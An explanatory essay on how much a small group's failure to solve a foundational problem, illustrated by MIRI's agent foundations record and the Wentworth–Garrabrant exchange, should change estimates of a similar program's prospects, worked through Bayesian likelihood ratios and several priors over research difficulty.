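# How much a small research group's lack of progress should change one's view of a similar research program

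## The question and the exchange that posed it

When a small research group works for years on a foundational problem without solving it, that is evidence about both the problem and the group. Anyone considering working on the same problem or a similar one, or funding that work, has to decide how much weight to give this evidence. The problem may be beyond any realistic effort. But the group may instead have been too small, used an approach that could never have worked, or pursued a slightly different goal. These explanations imply very different prospects for a later program, and the lack of a solution so far is consistent with all of them.

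The question came up in a discussion about agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents, goals and world-models are, and on how a system can reason about itself. An agent is, roughly, anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and its world-model is its internal picture of its surroundings. The research is meant as groundwork for building safe AI. The idea is that engineers will have trouble checking which goal a machine has if they cannot say what it means for a machine to have a goal.

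The discussion concerned the record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One problem MIRI worked on, known as tiling agents, is how to ensure that an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor preserves its original goals. MIRI's researchers modeled this with formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. The discussion took place while MIRI still had an active agent foundations program. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

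### What Wentworth proposed

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The AXRP interview podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) introduces him as an independent researcher focused on formalizing abstraction. On December 10, 2021, he posted *The Plan* on the web forum LessWrong. The first step is to sort out basic confusions about agency, and the second is to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. Wentworth left the third step blank as a joke and gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time.

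"In time" meant before the arrival of AI powerful enough to be a mortal danger, for which his median guess was 10 to 15 years. He also expected the field to go, in about five years, from one where nobody knows which questions to ask to one with a general roadmap and a set of tools. He said he based the five-year estimate on eyeballing the rate of progress and on a gut feeling about how close the existing ideas were to the right ones.

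The confusions he had in mind are very basic. Is an *E. coli* bacterium an agent, and if it is, does it have a world-model, or anything like a goal? Does a trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what do they want? What kind of thing is a human value, mathematically? Wentworth complained that the available answers fit one class of system and would probably fail on the next. He wanted to start with abstraction, meaning roughly how a high-level concept like "tree" can stand in for a mass of physical detail, because he thought progress on many of the other questions depended on it.

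So Wentworth was proposing a research program (a sustained line of work with a shared goal and a shared view of which subproblems matter) in an area MIRI had already worked on for years. *The Plan* is written as questions and answers, and in it he raised the obvious objection that progress had been slow, especially at MIRI, and asked why it should go so much faster now. He replied that MIRI had been asking not quite the right questions in not quite the right ways. He said it had mostly wanted to design an AI with particular guarantees and had mostly not been trying to understand agents in general. He added that he was criticizing MIRI because it was still the best organization at this sort of work.

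### The exchange with Garrabrant

Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher in MIRI's agent foundations group, disagreed in the comments. His first objection was that MIRI's researchers had been trying to understand agency in general all along, whatever their papers looked like.

Wentworth agreed that a vision of the general theory had been behind MIRI's work, but he did not think that working out the theory had been the main objective for most of MIRI's history. So, he wrote, MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that the field is very difficult. He was also optimistic because he had found the work tractable when he aimed directly at a general theory, and he expected fairly fast progress.

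Garrabrant then tried to say how large an *update* MIRI's record should cause. Both men use the word to mean the change in a probability after someone takes in evidence. Garrabrant made three claims about this update.

1. MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that Wentworth should probably update on its lack of progress at least as much as if MIRI had done the same thing as he was doing, but for half as long.
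2. This is not that large an update, because over the previous decade MIRI had on average only about four agent foundations researchers who were public-facing enough for outsiders to update on their lack of progress.
3. The attention directed at Wentworth's subgoal over the next decade, adjusted for the quality of the researchers, could plausibly be significantly larger than over the last one. Not all of it would come from Wentworth.

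The second claim is sensibly limited to public-facing researchers. Outsiders might not hear about a success by someone who works out of public view, so they can infer little from hearing nothing.

Neither man turned the claims into a total, but the sum is easy. Take as the unit the researcher-year, one researcher working full time for one year. Four researchers over ten years make 40 researcher-years, and "half as long" brings this down to 20. So on Garrabrant's account Wentworth should react at least as strongly as he would to news that a team of four had pursued his own program for five years without success. Twenty researcher-years is what a group of ten gets through in two years. That is not much to spend on a foundational problem, and it is why Garrabrant could hold that the record counts against Wentworth's program and also that it does not count for much. (The figure of four is his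 offhand estimate from inside the organization, not a head count, and the "at least" makes the 20 a floor.)

Wentworth replied that this all sounded right. Each also told readers that he endorsed the other's program. Both wanted the work to go on and thought the discouraging evidence was fairly weak.

They had different reasons for thinking so, though, and the difference matters over time. Wentworth's original reason was that MIRI had aimed at something else. If that is right, another twenty years of the same work without a solution would still be little evidence about his program. Garrabrant's reason was that few people had been working on the problem. On that view, the lack of progress becomes stronger evidence with each further researcher-year spent without a solution.

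Wentworth added that a large part of his better-than-even chance came from other people's work playing a central role, and that MIRI's agent foundations team was at the top of the list of people whose work was likely to do so. MIRI's record is therefore evidence both about how hard the problem is and about how much to expect from people he was counting on.

### What an absence of results is worth

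Talk of updating presupposes Bayes' rule, though neither Wentworth nor Garrabrant wrote down a formula. An example with whole numbers shows how the rule works.

Suppose that a hundred problems look alike from the outside. Fifty are tractable, meaning people could solve them with a realistic amount of effort, and fifty are intractable. A separate small team works on each problem for five years. The teams solve 15 of the tractable problems. They solve none of the intractable ones, since five years of a small team's work is well within a realistic amount of effort. That leaves 85 unsolved problems, of which 35 are tractable. Someone who knows only that a particular problem is still unsolved should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is tractable from 50% to 35 in 85, or about 41%.

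The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 80% to odds of 4. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times L$$

Here $L$ is the *likelihood ratio*. For the question at hand,

$$L = \frac{P(\text{no solution so far} \mid \text{tractable})}{P(\text{no solution so far} \mid \text{intractable})}$$

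where the bar means "given that the problem is". In the example, 35 of the 50 tractable problems are still unsolved, so the top of the fraction is 0.7. All of the intractable ones are unsolved, so the bottom is 1. Odds of 1 times 0.7 gives odds of 0.7, and to turn odds back into a probability one divides them by one plus themselves: 0.7/1.7 is again 41%.

The denominator is 1, or very near it, so $L$ depends almost entirely on the numerator, which is one minus the chance that the team would have succeeded by now if the problem were tractable. A lack of results is therefore evidence against tractability only to the extent that results were expected. If the teams would have solved 45 of the 50 tractable problems, $L$ is 0.1, and the probability that a still unsolved problem is tractable falls from 50% to 9%. If they would have solved only one, $L$ is 0.98, and the probability falls to 49.5%.

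Wentworth and Garrabrant both claimed that $L$ for MIRI's record is not far below 1, but they disagreed about why. Wentworth thought a group aiming at something else would probably not have produced the general theory even if it could be found. Garrabrant thought a group of four people at a time would probably not have produced it. Both reasons can be true, in which case $L$ is closer to 1 than either reason alone would make it.

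Unlike the first two, Garrabrant's third claim is about how much attention the subgoal will get over the next decade. That affects the chance that a solution arrives in time but not what the last decade showed, so it does not enter $L$. A problem that 40 researcher-years did not solve may well be solved with 400, so someone could accept a sizable update about difficulty and still think the plan a good bet because of the help it will get.

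Wentworth's firsthand experience, on the other hand, does fit the formula as a second piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio. The two ratios multiply as long as the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the problem is tractable. If early progress like his were twice as likely on a tractable problem as on an intractable one, the combined ratio in the example would be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the probability would be 58%, above where it started. A factor of 2 may be too high, because researchers on intractable problems also have encouraging early years, and an outsider who has only Wentworth's word for the progress might reasonably use something closer to 1.

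Calling an update "large" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the strength of the evidence or to the change in a person's probability. An $L$ of 0.7 lowers a probability of 50% by nine percentage points, but lowers one of 90% by less than four, to about 86%. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still report updates of different sizes. Garrabrant did not say which sense he meant when he called the update not that large. $L$ is the better measure of the evidence itself because it does not depend on where a person starts.

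### The quantities the inference needs

Judging Wentworth's program from MIRI's record requires estimates of six things, most of which came up in the exchange without being estimated precisely.

The first is a prior over a problem's difficulty, which is the total effort needed to solve it. The example's division of problems into tractable and intractable simplifies this. Someone who thinks a problem could plausibly take 50, 500 or 5,000 researcher-years will learn something different from 40 fruitless ones than someone who was sure it would take fewer than 100.

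The answer also depends on what MIRI produced, how much effort went into it, and how good the researchers were. Both men spoke of a lack of progress, but Wentworth also called every piece of MIRI's work that he discussed at least great, and a group with partial results has a better record than one with none. Garrabrant's figure of four researchers over a decade is a first estimate of the effort. He called the researchers' quality hard to factor in. On a problem like this, a year of one person's work may be worth several years of another's, or nothing.

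The fifth is the choice of approach. The simple example assumed that a team working on a tractable problem always makes some progress. But a team can spend years on a method that cannot succeed, and its failure is then mostly evidence about the method.

The last is overlap, or how many of the same subproblems two programs need solved. In judging his own prospects, Wentworth would have to give MIRI's record full weight if their programs needed all the same subproblems solved, and almost no weight if they had none in common. Garrabrant's "at least half as long" is in effect a guess at the overlap.

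## How failure to solve a problem changes the estimate of its difficulty

Suppose four researchers work on one problem for ten years and do not solve it. The numbers are illustrative and based on Garrabrant's rough figure for MIRI. To leave out the complications of MIRI's case, the example assumes that the team is of ordinary quality, its approach could work, it would recognize a solution, and outsiders know only that it has not found one. Before the work began, an observer thought the problem was 50% likely to be tractable. How far should 40 researcher-years without a solution lower that estimate?

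To work out $L$, the observer needs a model of how research effort turns into success.

### A constant chance of success

In the simplest model, every researcher-year spent on a tractable problem has the same chance of success, whatever came before it. Imagine a large number of such problems. Some amount of effort on each, call it $M$, leaves half of them unsolved. Another $M$ leaves a quarter, and another an eighth. $M$ is the half-chance effort: the effort that gives an even chance of success if the problem is tractable. After effort $E$, the unsolved fraction is $2^{-E/M}$. If failure is certain on an intractable problem, this fraction is also the likelihood ratio:

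$$L = 2^{-E/M}$$

The table below shows how 40 fruitless researcher-years change the 50% prior for three values of $M$. The last two columns give the chance that a block of 40 researcher-years solves the problem, allowing for the possibility that it is intractable.

| $M$ (researcher-years) | $L$ | Chance the problem is tractable, after the failure | Chance that the first 40 succeed | Chance that the next 40 succeed, after the failure |
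|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0625 | 5.9% | 46.9% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 0.574 | 36.5% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| 500 | 0.946 | 48.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The sooner an optimist expected success, the more the failure counts against that optimism. An $M$ of 10 means that four people had an even chance of finishing in two and a half years. They worked for four such periods without success, so an observer who was confident of $M = 10$ should now think the problem is almost certainly intractable. With an $M$ of 500, the same four people would have needed 125 years for an even chance, so a decade without success was to be expected.

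The optimist ($M = 10$) also ends up less hopeful than the moderate ($M = 50$). The optimist was more than twice as hopeful before the failure, but is only about a third as hopeful as the moderate after it.

Wentworth's forecast of a general roadmap in about five years puts him nearer the optimistic end. If it meant an even chance of a full solution from four people over five years, $M$ would be 20, $L$ would be 0.25, and the 50% would fall to 20%. This overstates the drop, since a roadmap is less than a solution and he was counting on a whole field's work, but it illustrates how strongly a lack of progress can count against a fast forecast.

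Oddly, in this model, if the problem is tractable, the next 40 researcher-years are exactly as likely to solve it as the first 40 were. For an observer who is certain of $M$, failure therefore changes only the estimated chance that the problem is tractable. Few people are that certain. If the observer instead gives equal weight to the three values of $M$ in the table, the average of the three ratios is 0.53, and the chance that the problem is tractable falls to about 35%. Within that 35%, the share of $M = 10$ falls from a third to 4%, and the share of $M = 500$ rises from a third to 60%. This observer learns that the problem is somewhat less likely to be tractable, and that if it is tractable, it is probably not easy.

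### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

Using three values of $M$ is a crude way to express uncertainty about difficulty. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) proposes a smoother one. It assumes that each problem has an unknown difficulty $D$, and that work on the problem yields nothing until the resources spent reach $D$, when it is completely solved. The model is meant for problems like economical fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, where experts would hesitate to name even the order of magnitude of $D$. As a rough test for this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from $X$ to $10X$ should hold more than 30% of the probability.

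His approximation is to treat every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that reaches $D$, between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$. Statisticians call such a prior log-uniform, because it is flat on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the whole range has width $\ln(y/x)$, and effort $z$ covers $\ln(z/x)$ of it. Therefore

$$P(\text{success before } z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

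The slope of this curve, $1/(z\ln(y/x))$, is the chance, as judged at the outset, that success comes with the unit of effort at $z$. Now suppose that people have spent $z$ and failed. Every value of $D$ below $z$ is out. The values above $z$ had a total probability of $\ln(y/z)/\ln(y/x)$, and dividing the slope by this total gives

$$P(\text{success from the next unit} \mid \text{failure up to } z) = \frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

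The lower limit $x$ has cancelled, so once a team has passed the earliest point at which the problem might have been solved, the forecast does not depend on where that point was.

Let $x$ be 5 researcher-years and $y$ be 5,000. Each factor of ten then has a third of the probability, slightly more than Cotton-Barratt's 30%, which he says can go up or down. With no past effort, the next 200 researcher-years have a $\ln 40/\ln 1000$, or 53%, chance of solving the problem. After 40 researcher-years without success, another 200 would bring the total to 240 and have a $\ln 6/\ln 125$, or 37%, chance of solving it.

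That is a real drop, but many funders would still consider the program. The median estimate of the difficulty changes more, from about 158 researcher-years to about 447. After 40 researcher-years without success, an observer should therefore add nearly 300 researcher-years to the estimated total. The increase is this large because much of the original hope lay in solutions that needed little work, which the team has now ruled out.

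These percentages assume that $D$ lies within the range. Comparing the log-uniform prior with the constant-rate table requires restoring the 50% chance that the problem is intractable. If the problem is tractable, the chance that 40 researcher-years fail to solve it is $\ln 125/\ln 1000 = 0.70$. This is $L$, and it lowers the probability that the problem is tractable from 50% to 41%. A second decade without a solution from the same four people would have an $L$ of only 0.86, because going from 40 to 80 researcher-years is a single doubling, whereas the first decade covered three doublings above the lower limit. Someone using the log-uniform prior should therefore update less and less on continued failure by a team that stays the same size. With a constant rate, the second decade would count as much as the first.

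The example gives each doubling a 10% chance at the outset. The 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same figure as its baseline for an ordinary problem. In the comments, its author considers a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without success. The author thinks the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably more than 1%, because the student might find a trick. A commenter replies that an estimate below 1% is reasonable if the student has tried every tool available and cannot learn new ones. That seems right, and it shows a limit of the log-uniform prior, which suits people who know how long they have worked and little else. In the running example, the next doubling has a 14% chance under this prior, but an observer who knew that the four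 researchers had run out of ideas should give a much lower estimate.

The upper limit needs more care than the lower one. If $y$ is 50,000 instead of 5,000, the next 200 researcher-years have a 40% chance of solving the problem if there was no past effort, and a 25% chance after 40 researcher-years of failure. Raising the limit tenfold thus lowers the chance almost as much as the decade of failure did, and people can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the most work that a foundational problem could plausibly take.

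Cotton-Barratt argues in a follow-up essay that logarithmic returns also appear in fields that contain many different problems. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources devoted to developing them grew exponentially. He expects the pattern to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher. A field with a handful of researchers may still be near its start. If its early years are unusually productive, failure in those years is somewhat stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the example implies.

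#### Doing without a ceiling

A Pareto distribution avoids the need for an upper limit. The argument for it starts from complete ignorance of scale. If an observer has no idea whether a problem takes days or centuries, the prior should keep its shape when the unit changes, and only a power law does that. After failure up to $z$, the chance that the difficulty exceeds $c$ times $z$ is $c^{-a}$, where $a$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the tail thins out. The chance of success from the next unit of effort is

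$$\frac{a}{z}$$

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used this distribution to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a human can. They did not try to forecast when AGI itself would arrive. Their introduction, in a passage reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper*, compares reaching that point to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. Fallenstein was a MIRI research associate at the time, so people close to MIRI were thinking about this sort of inference well before Wentworth's plan.

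The Pareto and log-uniform formulas have the same shape, with $a$ in place of $1/\ln(y/z)$, which is about 0.2 in the running example. The chance of success depends heavily on $a$. After 40 failed researcher-years, the next 200 have a 30% chance of success if $a = 0.2$ and an 83% chance if $a = 1$. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive $a$ from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. He also thinks most people will find it easier to name a plausible ceiling than a plausible $a$, which is a good practical reason to prefer his log-uniform version.

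### Counting failed trials

A Pareto distribution with $a = 1$ amounts to a familiar rule of thumb: an effort that has gone on for some time without success has an even chance of succeeding within the same time again. Something very close to this follows from an old result of Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past $n$ days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of rising every day, and that before any evidence every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, sets out, $n$ sunrises in a row turn this flat prior into the density $(n+1)\theta^n$. The probability of another sunrise is the average of $\theta$ under that density:

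$$P(\text{sunrise tomorrow}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If $n$ attempts at a research problem have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. Counting each year as one attempt, ten fruitless years would leave a 1 in 12 chance for the eleventh.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applies this rule to AGI and then explains why the result is unreliable. It counts 64 failed years from the founding of AI research in 1956 to 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But with $n = 0$, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, odds that hardly anyone would have accepted for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month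 trials.

Both defects seriously distort the result in the running example. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $1/(n+1)$. If each year counts as a trial, $L$ is 1/11 and the chance that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 8%. If each researcher-year counts as a trial, $L$ is 1/41 and the chance falls to 2%, even though the team and the problem are the same. The failure looks like strong evidence against tractability only because the rule assumes an unreasonably high chance of success at the start, as in the first row of the table.

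Davidson's remedy is to let people choose the expectation. His method needs a starting date, a definition of a trial, and two numbers. One is the first-trial probability, $1/N$, or how likely the first trial is to succeed. The other is the number of virtual successes, $v$, which measures how firmly someone holds to the first-trial probability as failures come in. After $n$ failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is

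$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case with $N = 2$ and $v = 1$. Davidson calls his priors "semi-informative" because he chooses $N$ using common sense and comparisons with other projects, rather than assuming he knows nothing.

With one virtual success, $N - 1$ trials give an even chance of success. If a trial is a researcher-year, then $N - 1$ is the half-chance effort $M$. The chance that trial number $j$ fails, given that all the earlier ones did, is $(M+j-1)/(M+j)$. Multiply these together for $n$ trials and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

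$$L = \frac{M}{M + n}$$

For 40 failed researcher-years this gives 0.2, 0.56 and 0.93 at $M$ = 10, 50 and 500, so the chance that the problem is tractable falls to 17%, 36% and 48%. The constant-rate model gave 5.9%, 36.5% and 48.6%. The two models nearly agree except for the optimist ($M$ = 10), whose chance is nearly three times as high here. An observer who is unsure of the chance of success per year can respond to failure by lowering their estimate of it, so they don't have to conclude as quickly that the problem is intractable.

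The number of virtual successes, $v$, determines how much failure lowers the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 50 trials fail, the chance for the next trial falls to 1 in 105 with ten virtual successes, 1 in 150 with one, and 1 in 600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the extremes implausible and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. As $v$ grows without limit, the chance stops responding to failure, and the result is the constant-rate model. After a very large number of failures, the starting expectation hardly matters, and the forecast approaches a Pareto distribution with $a$ equal to $v$. The differences between the models therefore come mostly from how easy the problem looked at the start and how sure anyone was about that.

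For AGI, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1 in 300 per calendar year, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He bases this on several comparison classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and he calls all the arguments fairly weak. Sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance to 1 in 364. He concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence that it would take much longer. Anyone who gave AGI a very low probability in the following decades must have done so mainly because they thought, before the field began, that the task would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson also tried starting with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. After the 64 failures, these had 7%, 36% and 56% of the weight, much as the easy version of the problem lost weight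 in the earlier mixture of three values of $M$.

#### What to count as a trial

Counting trials in years or researcher-years makes little difference for a team of constant size, as long as one adjusts the first-trial probability to match, but it matters a good deal for a growing field. Davidson rejected counting each researcher-year as a trial because, with exponential growth, this concentrates most of the probability of success in a narrow span of years. He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial, so that every doubling of the total contains about 70 trials.

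He derives this from a standard economic model of research. Let $A$ be the level of a technology and $R$ the total researcher-years spent on it. In the model, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers times $A^{\phi}$, where $\phi$ measures how far earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If $\phi$ is less than 1, which he takes the historical record to support, then $A$ is proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$. Each 1% increase in $R$ therefore raises $A$ by a fixed percentage. If each percentage step in the technology is equally likely to be the one that produces the result, so is each 1% increase in total research. This is Cotton-Barratt's point about doublings, reached by a different route. (The assumption about equal percentage steps does most of the work, and Davidson says it is not a trivial one.)

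A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post on Davidson's framework, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The objection is fair against Laplace's rule but weaker against Davidson, who suggests choosing a more meaningful probability, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and calculating the first-trial probability from it. The forecast is then practically the same whether a trial is a year or a month. The 10% is still arbitrary, however a trial is defined.

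### Where the models break

#### Problems that may be impossible

Under the log-uniform and Pareto distributions, and under Davidson's basic method, enough effort is certain to succeed eventually. Laplace's rule similarly excludes the possibility that the sun will always rise. As Costa points out, the probability of this stays at zero however many sunrises we observe, because a flat prior gives no weight to the exact value $\theta = 1$. In 1939 the statistician Harold Jeffreys instead placed half of the prior probability on that value. Observing $n$ sunrises then favors "always" over Laplace's flat prior by a factor of $n + 1$. Likewise, $n$ failures in research favor "impossible" by the same factor, so ten fruitless years would turn even odds into 11 to 1 in favor of impossibility. Costa objects that the weight on the special value is arbitrary and that the data cannot supply it. That is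 true, but a weight of zero is just as arbitrary and, for a foundational problem, less sensible.

Davidson accounts in the same way for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He initially gives this a 20% probability, then updates on the 64 failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the 20% rises only to 23%, but with 1 in 20 it rises to 52%. According to his replies to comments on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Laplace's rule raises the probability of impossibility to 92% and leaves a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 leaves 6.3%. A forecaster who was less hopeful at the start therefore ends up more hopeful. The observers with $M = 10$ and $M = 50$ reversed order for the same reason.

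In reply to a comment on the Global Priorities Project essay, Cotton-Barratt advises estimating the chance that the problem is possible given everything known today, and multiplying the value of working on it by that chance. This is fine for someone deciding what to do next, but it does not help someone who wants to know how far the record should have moved the estimate, which is the question Wentworth and Garrabrant were discussing. That requires both updates, which are easy to calculate with the log-uniform prior. In the running example, the chance that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 41%, and the chance that the next 200 researcher-years succeed if it is tractable falls from 53% to 37%. The overall chance that they succeed is the product of the two, and it falls by nearly half, from 27% to 15%, although the chance of tractability falls by only nine points.

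We can also run the calculation in reverse to check people's stated reactions. Another commenter on the essay imagined an engineer who thinks a bridge design is 25% likely to be possible, and who would drop below 10% after working on it for a certain time without success. A drop from 25% to 10% takes the odds from 1/3 to 1/9, so $L$ is 1/3. The engineer must therefore have expected at least a two-thirds chance of success within that time if the design was possible. Similarly, someone who says that MIRI's record cut their confidence from 25% to 10% must think that about four researchers would probably have solved the problem in a decade if it was solvable.

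#### Known limits on the effort required

Sometimes people know that a problem needs at least a certain amount of work. An extra $100 will not finish fusion today, for example, even though nobody knows how hard fusion is. A commenter on the tractability post gives the example of the COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

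The lower limit $x$ did not affect the forecast for a problem already assumed to be tractable, but it does affect $L$. For 40 researcher-years without success and a ceiling of 5,000, $L$ is 0.57 if the problem could have been solved after one researcher-year, 0.70 if after five, and 0.87 if after 20. If it needed at least 40, $L$ is 1 and the observer should not update. Anyone who thinks a theory of agents would need 100 researcher-years of groundwork, however good the ideas, can therefore disregard the decade's lack of progress, provided they thought so before the decade began.

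Davidson tested a softer version of this by assuming that a project needs several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of success then starts very low, rises, and eventually declines. He tuned this model and his basic one to give the same overall chance of success in the first 100 years, and after about 50 years they agreed to within a factor of about two. After only a decade, as with the team in the example, the basic model may still overstate how informative the failure is.

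A ceiling distorts the estimate in the other direction. With $y$ at 5,000, the chance of success per researcher-year falls until about 1,840 and then rises, since the solution must come before the ceiling is reached. A team that had failed for 4,900 researcher-years would have twice the chance of success per researcher-year of a team that had failed for 40. With a real problem, a sensible person would instead decide that the ceiling was wrong. The log-uniform formula is best used for effort well below $y$, and Davidson recommends it only where there is a good reason to believe in a ceiling.

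#### Success as all or nothing

Every calculation so far has assumed that a team has either the whole solution or nothing. Cotton-Barratt agrees that this is not always a good model. He also warns against fixing it by splitting the problem into sub-questions and counting how many the team has answered. One of ten sub-questions may account for nearly all the difficulty, in which case a team that has answered the other nine is hardly closer to a solution than when it started.

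## Whether the group made no progress

People who say that a group "made no progress" often mean more than that it hasn't solved its problem. They may also mean that it produced nothing useful along the way or fell behind its forecasts. MIRI clearly did not reach its final goal, a theory of agents that could serve as a basis for building safe AI. It is less clear whether it also produced nothing useful or was slower than expected. Each of these claims needs its own likelihood ratio.

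### What partial results are worth

Take again the hundred problems, half of them tractable, of which the teams solve 15. Suppose now that some of the teams without a solution have a useful partial result to show for their time:

| Outcome | Tractable problems | Intractable problems | $L$ | Chance the problem is tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, with a useful partial result | 25 | 25 | 1 | 50% |
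| Unsolved, with nothing useful | 10 | 25 | 0.4 | 29% |
| All unsolved problems | 35 | 50 | 0.7 | 41% |

An observer who knows that the team has nothing useful to show should lower their probability from 50% to 29%, rather than to 41% as in the original example. If the team has a useful partial result, the observer should stay at 50%.

The counts are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If 35 of the teams on intractable problems had partial results instead of 25, $L$ would be 0.71 with a partial result and 0.67 without one, so whether a team had one would hardly matter. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful results come more easily on tractable problems. Some kinds of result probably don't. Mathematicians can prove many neat theorems related to a problem that nobody will ever solve. A partial result is good evidence of tractability when it removes an obstacle that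 any full solution would have to overcome.

### MIRI's two research programs

MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. In 2017 it started a second program and told donors that it would explore new research directions while continuing to push on agent foundations (MIRI 2017). But it later said that the new directions were its main focus until 2020.

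Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the new program in *2018 Update* (2018). The program's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI systems by making many small corrections to them. MIRI wanted a method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, so the program could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that agent foundations required. MIRI kept most of the results private.

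MIRI's reports on this program became more pessimistic each year. *2018 in Review* (2019) described progress as still in line with high expectations, though significantly slower than MIRI would have liked. By December 2019, MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more mildly that there had been less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back.

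MIRI's verdict of "largely failed" concerned the program begun in 2017, though readers often take it as a judgment on agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named a new agent foundations framework as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. The verdict is only weak evidence about the theoretical work.

The new program's failure should still lower confidence in agent foundations somewhat. In 2018 Soares had described the program as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles, and he thought that people who weren't excited by MIRI's earlier theory probably wouldn't be excited by this either. How much confidence should fall depends on why the program failed, which Soares did not know. He listed MIRI's own execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes. Of these, only inherent difficulty would count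 directly against a different program.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans and supported both programs on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and communications, and at the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team left. The team had worked at MIRI for about eleven years, but for most of the last seven MIRI's leaders had put their main hopes in other work.

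### What the agent foundations work produced

The best-known result is logical induction, from 2016, which addresses a gap in probability theory. Someone who has not computed the trillionth digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Under the standard rules, however, the probability has to be 0 or 1. The digit follows from the definition of pi, and the rules assume a reasoner who already knows all the consequences of what it knows, which no real reasoner does. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

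According to Soares, a few years earlier nobody could have written down a theory of how to do this even in principle. He also said that it was not a full answer and that it had no practical use for machine learning researchers, nor was it meant to. Its relation to ordinary Bayesian reasoning also remained unsettled. Two of the researchers later devised a Bayesian version, but it works by regularly consulting a logical inductor, which MIRI conceded was arguably cheating.

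*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is an informal survey of the obstacles to a formal theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. A real machine is inside its environment, is too small to hold a complete model of it, and has to reason about itself as one more physical thing in it. *Embedded Agency* does not claim to overcome these obstacles, but it adds the argument that MIRI's apparently separate research topics all concern one problem, which is that nobody knows how to characterize good reasoning by such an agent. Wentworth's five-year forecast was for a roadmap, and by that standard a good survey of the obstacles is progress if it has identified the right ones.

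Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, address one of these obstacles. The usual model begins with an agent, an environment and a fixed channel through which they affect each other. The Cartesian frames framework doesn't take these as given. The boundary between agent and environment depends on how someone chooses to divide up a physical situation, and the framework lets people compare divisions. Garrabrant used it to work out what it means for one agent to be part of another and for one choice to come before another. The framework gave researchers better terms for the problem but left most of it unsolved, and the posts that introduced it end with directions for future work.

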